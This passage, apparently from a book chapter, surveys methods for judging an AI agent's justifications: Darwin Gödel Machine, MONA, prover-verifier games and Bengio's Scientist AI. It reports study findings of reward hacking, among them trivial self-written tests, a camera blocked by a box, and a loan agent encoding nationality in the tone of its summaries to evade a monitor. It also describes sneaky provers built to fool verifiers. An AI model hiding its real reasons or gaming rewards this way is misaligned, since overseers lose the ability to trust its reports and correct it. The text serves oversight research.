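The machine only has to prove which value is larger, without calculating either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time it takes to install the change.

Judging a justification is mechanical in this design. The machine can extend a proof only by fixed operations, such as quoting an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so every step is valid. The justification is also faithful, because the machine makes the change only when it has found the proof.

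However, the proof is only as reliable as its axioms, just as the rules in Mitchell and colleagues' method are only as reliable as the domain theory. A valid proof could also be millions of lines long. A computer could check it, but no person could follow it, so even this rule allows actions that work for reasons nobody understands.

The rule also has a serious drawback, because the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove is worthwhile. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine has limited time to search for proofs. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, humans can't do much either. But people often try out improvements and adopt them without a proof. A Gödel machine could do the same if it proved that a trial was worth the resources it would use, though nobody knows how to write useful axioms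 about the behaviour of a large language model.

### Trials in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the proof and kept the self-modification. Their system starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and the software that lets it read, edit and run code. The language model never changes, but the agent can rewrite the software around it. In each round, the system does the following:

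1. It selects an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have produced few modified versions so far.
2. It examines that agent's test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The agent adds the feature to its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot. They also tested the best agents with other language models and on the benchmark they had not been developed for:

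| Test | Original agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini as the language model | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, using the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, using the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The useful changes included more precise editing tools and a routine that makes several attempts and picks the best. Progress soon slowed when the original agent, rather than its improved versions, made all the modifications. Progress also suffered when the system kept only the latest agent, because one bad change then made later improvements harder.

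Each proposed feature is a rough hypothesis about what will help, but nobody has to accept the reasoning behind it. A change can lower the score and still stay in the archive, as happened twice among the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent. A rule requiring each change to improve the score immediately would have rejected both.

Trials therefore find improvements that a demand for proof would miss, but they don't show why a change works. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes selected only for their scores could introduce weaknesses that the benchmark doesn't measure, or make the code too complicated for people to understand. They ran the agents in isolated environments, recorded every change and found no harmful behaviour. The tests with other models and tasks partly substitute for an explanation, because a change that still helps in new conditions is less likely to depend on a quirk of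 the original test.

Later systems go further in this direction. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which agents to modify based on how productive all their descendants are. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes another system, Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications.

### Approval in place of later rewards

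In a third approach, an overseer's judgement determines what the agent learns, rather than proof or results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of actions its designers would not have wanted.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

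r(s, a) + expected later rewards

while MONA favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose the greenhouse agent earns its reward from the thermometer reading and can spend tonight on one of three projects. The figures are invented:

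| Tonight's project | Reward tonight | Later rewards | Grower's approval | Ordinary score | MONA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the thermometer next to a lamp | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Seal gaps in the glass | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Fill barrels with water | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

An ordinary agent learns to move the thermometer because the later rewards raise the score of the action that made them possible. Under MONA, those rewards affect only the actions taken on later nights. A MONA agent that moves the thermometer by chance will see high readings for the rest of the winter, but training won't make it more likely to do so again.

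Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that, at each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not any later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is.

A MONA agent can miss useful actions whose benefits its overseer doesn't foresee. The water in the barrels stores heat during the day and releases it at night, but this grower doesn't know that, so she sees no point in the barrels and the agent doesn't learn to fill them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance.

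A written justification could reduce this problem, since the agent could explain to the grower how the barrels work. Farquhar and colleagues consider letting the agent explain its action before the overseer decides, but warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. For example, an agent that can persuade the grower to buy barrels may also be able to persuade her that the thermometer belongs beside the lamp.

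### What the MONA experiments found

In the first experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests and then poor code that passed them. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, so that training would have room to improve its performance.

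In the second experiment, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. By design, nationality always indicated the rewarded decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although it almost never mentioned nationality in its summaries. It had learned to hide the information in their tone. In one summary, it noted that a Welsh teacher had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it warned that her income left an "extremely low margin". Such changes greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but had no effect on the MONA agent's, which was about as high as it could be without using nationality.

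This justification clearly hid the real reason. Each sentence in the summary looked like a sensible comment on somebody's finances, so a judge who read only the summary would have had little reason to object. But the monitor may not be why the agent learned to hide nationality. When the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, it still left nationality out, probably because it had been reluctant to mention it before training.

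The third experiment used a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The round was meant to end after one box, but the agent could block the camera with a box and then push both in. Agents that considered rewards far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. Even when the researchers added a lot of noise to the overseer's estimates, they could find a planning horizon at which the agent did the task well without cheating.

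In the loan task, the researchers tried basing approval on what happened when an unchanging copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. An overseer must therefore base approval on whether an action looks like a good idea rather than on how it turned out.

MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test answers, so designers have to keep each step small enough to judge. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to need it.

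MONA also doesn't require the agent to understand its actions. Like the myopic agents that Richens and colleagues studied, a MONA agent can do well without a world model, because it only has to learn what the overseer approves of. The agent may seal the gaps in the glass without knowing, as the grower does, why this should work.

### Justifications that a weaker judge can check

An overseer can judge a justification only if it is clear enough to check. At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as this training continued.

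The researchers then trained a model, the prover, to convince a much smaller one, the verifier. They wanted two properties:

- *Completeness* means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them.
- *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it.

To get both, they trained the prover in two roles. The helpful prover had to give correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and the sneaky prover had to give convincing but incorrect ones. In each round, they first trained a verifier on solutions from earlier rounds and then trained the prover against it. If V′ is the verifier's score minus the average score for the same problem and role, the prover's reward was:

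| Role | Convincing and correct | Convincing but incorrect | No more convincing than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | V′ | −V′ | −1 |
| Sneaky | −V′ | V′ | −1 |

The sneaky prover gives the verifier practice with the mistakes it is most likely to miss. Over successive rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to fool the verifier, and their errors became more subtle. In one late example, the only mistake was in turning a sentence into an equation. People seemed to find the later solutions harder to judge, but this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

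The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and easier for people to check. By the end, they were as easy to check as the original model's solutions and were correct much more often. But they were less accurate than those of the model rewarded only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the legibility tax by separating the model's reasoning from its justification of the answer. The model could reason in whatever way worked best, then write a clear justification. This would also fit OpenAI's policy of hiding the reasoning from graders, who would need to grade only the justification. The disadvantage is that the justification might not describe how the model found the answer. They accept this because by legibility they mean only that a reader can check the solution.

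That is enough for a maths problem, because a solution's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or why. It isn't enough for the blinds over the cracked pane, where the stated reason is true but the purpose is the problem.

### A predictor that judges proposed actions

A judge could also ignore the agent's argument and work out the action's consequences itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as one use of a system called Scientist AI. The system combines a world model, which generates causal theories that might explain the data and gives each a probability, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

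Before an agent acts, the system estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if this is above a set threshold. Averaging over the theories gives

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

Suppose the greenhouse agent proposes lighting an old gas heater. One theory, with a probability of 90%, is that the flue is clear and the risk of harm is 0.1%. The other, with a probability of 10%, is that the flue is blocked and the risk is 40%. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 4.1%. The system blocks the action because this is above its threshold of 1%. A judge that considered only the most likely theory would have allowed it.

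Bengio and colleagues want this judge to be non-agentic. They hold that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world, so they design the system to have no goals and only estimate probabilities. It keeps no memory between questions. It also treats "someone wrote X" as a different claim from "X is true", so an agent's justification would be evidence of what the agent wrote, and the system would have to assess separately whether the justification was correct.

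This judge's decisions may also be hard to follow. The theories should be readable, and users should be able to ask for more detail about any part of an explanation. But Bengio and colleagues expect the neural network that applies the theories to give many answers that nobody can fully interpret, much as a physicist can't always explain a quick intuition about flowing water. The system might block the gas heater for a good reason that the grower can't understand.

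Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero (2025), to develop AI that is safe by design. Its formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), relies on a training method that never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that few of the predictors that training could start from are like this, and that nothing in training favours them. Under these and other assumptions, it proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose use, with safeguards, carries more than a specified level of harm.

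*AI Safety* (2026) describes how the predictor might fit into a larger system. If an agent proposed installing a software patch, for example, the predictor would first estimate the likely benefits and harms, and the uncertainty. The predictor could forecast the patch's effects on the world, but causing them would not improve its training score.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true, and the claim that dangerous predictors are rare is hard to test. An honest predictor can also make ordinary mistakes, and an agent that submits enough proposals may find them. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

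### Whether choosing experiments is acting

Scientist AI is also meant to help with research by proposing experiments that would distinguish between its theories. One objection is that choosing an experiment is a way of acting on the world, because it determines what people do next. A system that always seeks more information also seems to have a goal.

Bengio and colleagues themselves raise a general version of this objection. Even a system that only answers questions affects the world through the people who use its answers. Suppose it predicts a shortage of heaters, growers rush to buy them, and the prediction comes true. If it had predicted no shortage, that might have come true as well. A system that could choose between two self-fulfilling predictions would have some control over events, even though whichever one it chose would be accurate.

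One remedy is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, which leaves only one prediction to make. The reply about experiments is that the system only calculates which ones are likely to be informative, while people decide whether to run them. The guardrail should reject dangerous or unethical proposals. The system might also propose tampering with the source of its information, such as a thermometer, so the question should exclude such experiments and treat the system's own workings as outside the situation.

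The reply is convincing if people actually make the decision. If software automatically ran the most informative experiment, added the result to the data and repeated the process, the system as a whole would observe, choose and act in a loop. Having a scientist approve every proposal without understanding it would make little difference. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that anyone could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly feeding it its own outputs and new observations.

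### When the agent knows more than its judge

The grower who can check a claim about a vent may be unable to check one about a gene network. The experiments with provers and verifiers are somewhat encouraging, because a judge can recognise a good solution without being able to solve the problem. Training worked with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced poor solutions. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes too easily.

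However, the researchers used an answer key for the maths problems to train both models. For a question nobody can answer, they would have no way to tell the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's.

The grower could instead ask someone who knows more. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market, where traders bet on how well an action will turn out. In the loan task, the traders might notice the nationality hidden in the summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders expected it to do well. Asking for their reasons would help, but the overseer would have to judge those reasons.

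Bengio and colleagues propose making the judge at least as capable as the agent, but people who can't check the agent's justification probably can't check the judge's verdict either. LawZero's argument doesn't require checking each verdict, because it depends on whether the training method produces honest predictors. Experts can study that in advance, but a grower who uses the system has to trust their answer.

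If she can't follow the agent's reasons, she can still ask for a prediction and test it on a small scale. The agent might predict that one barrel of water will make the greenhouse half a degree warmer at dawn, and she could try one barrel before approving twenty. Letting results influence approval brought cheating back in the loan task, so she should run the trial herself and use a thermometer that the agent can't move. She would also have to consider harms that the trial can't reveal, such as the floor giving way under the weight of twenty barrels.
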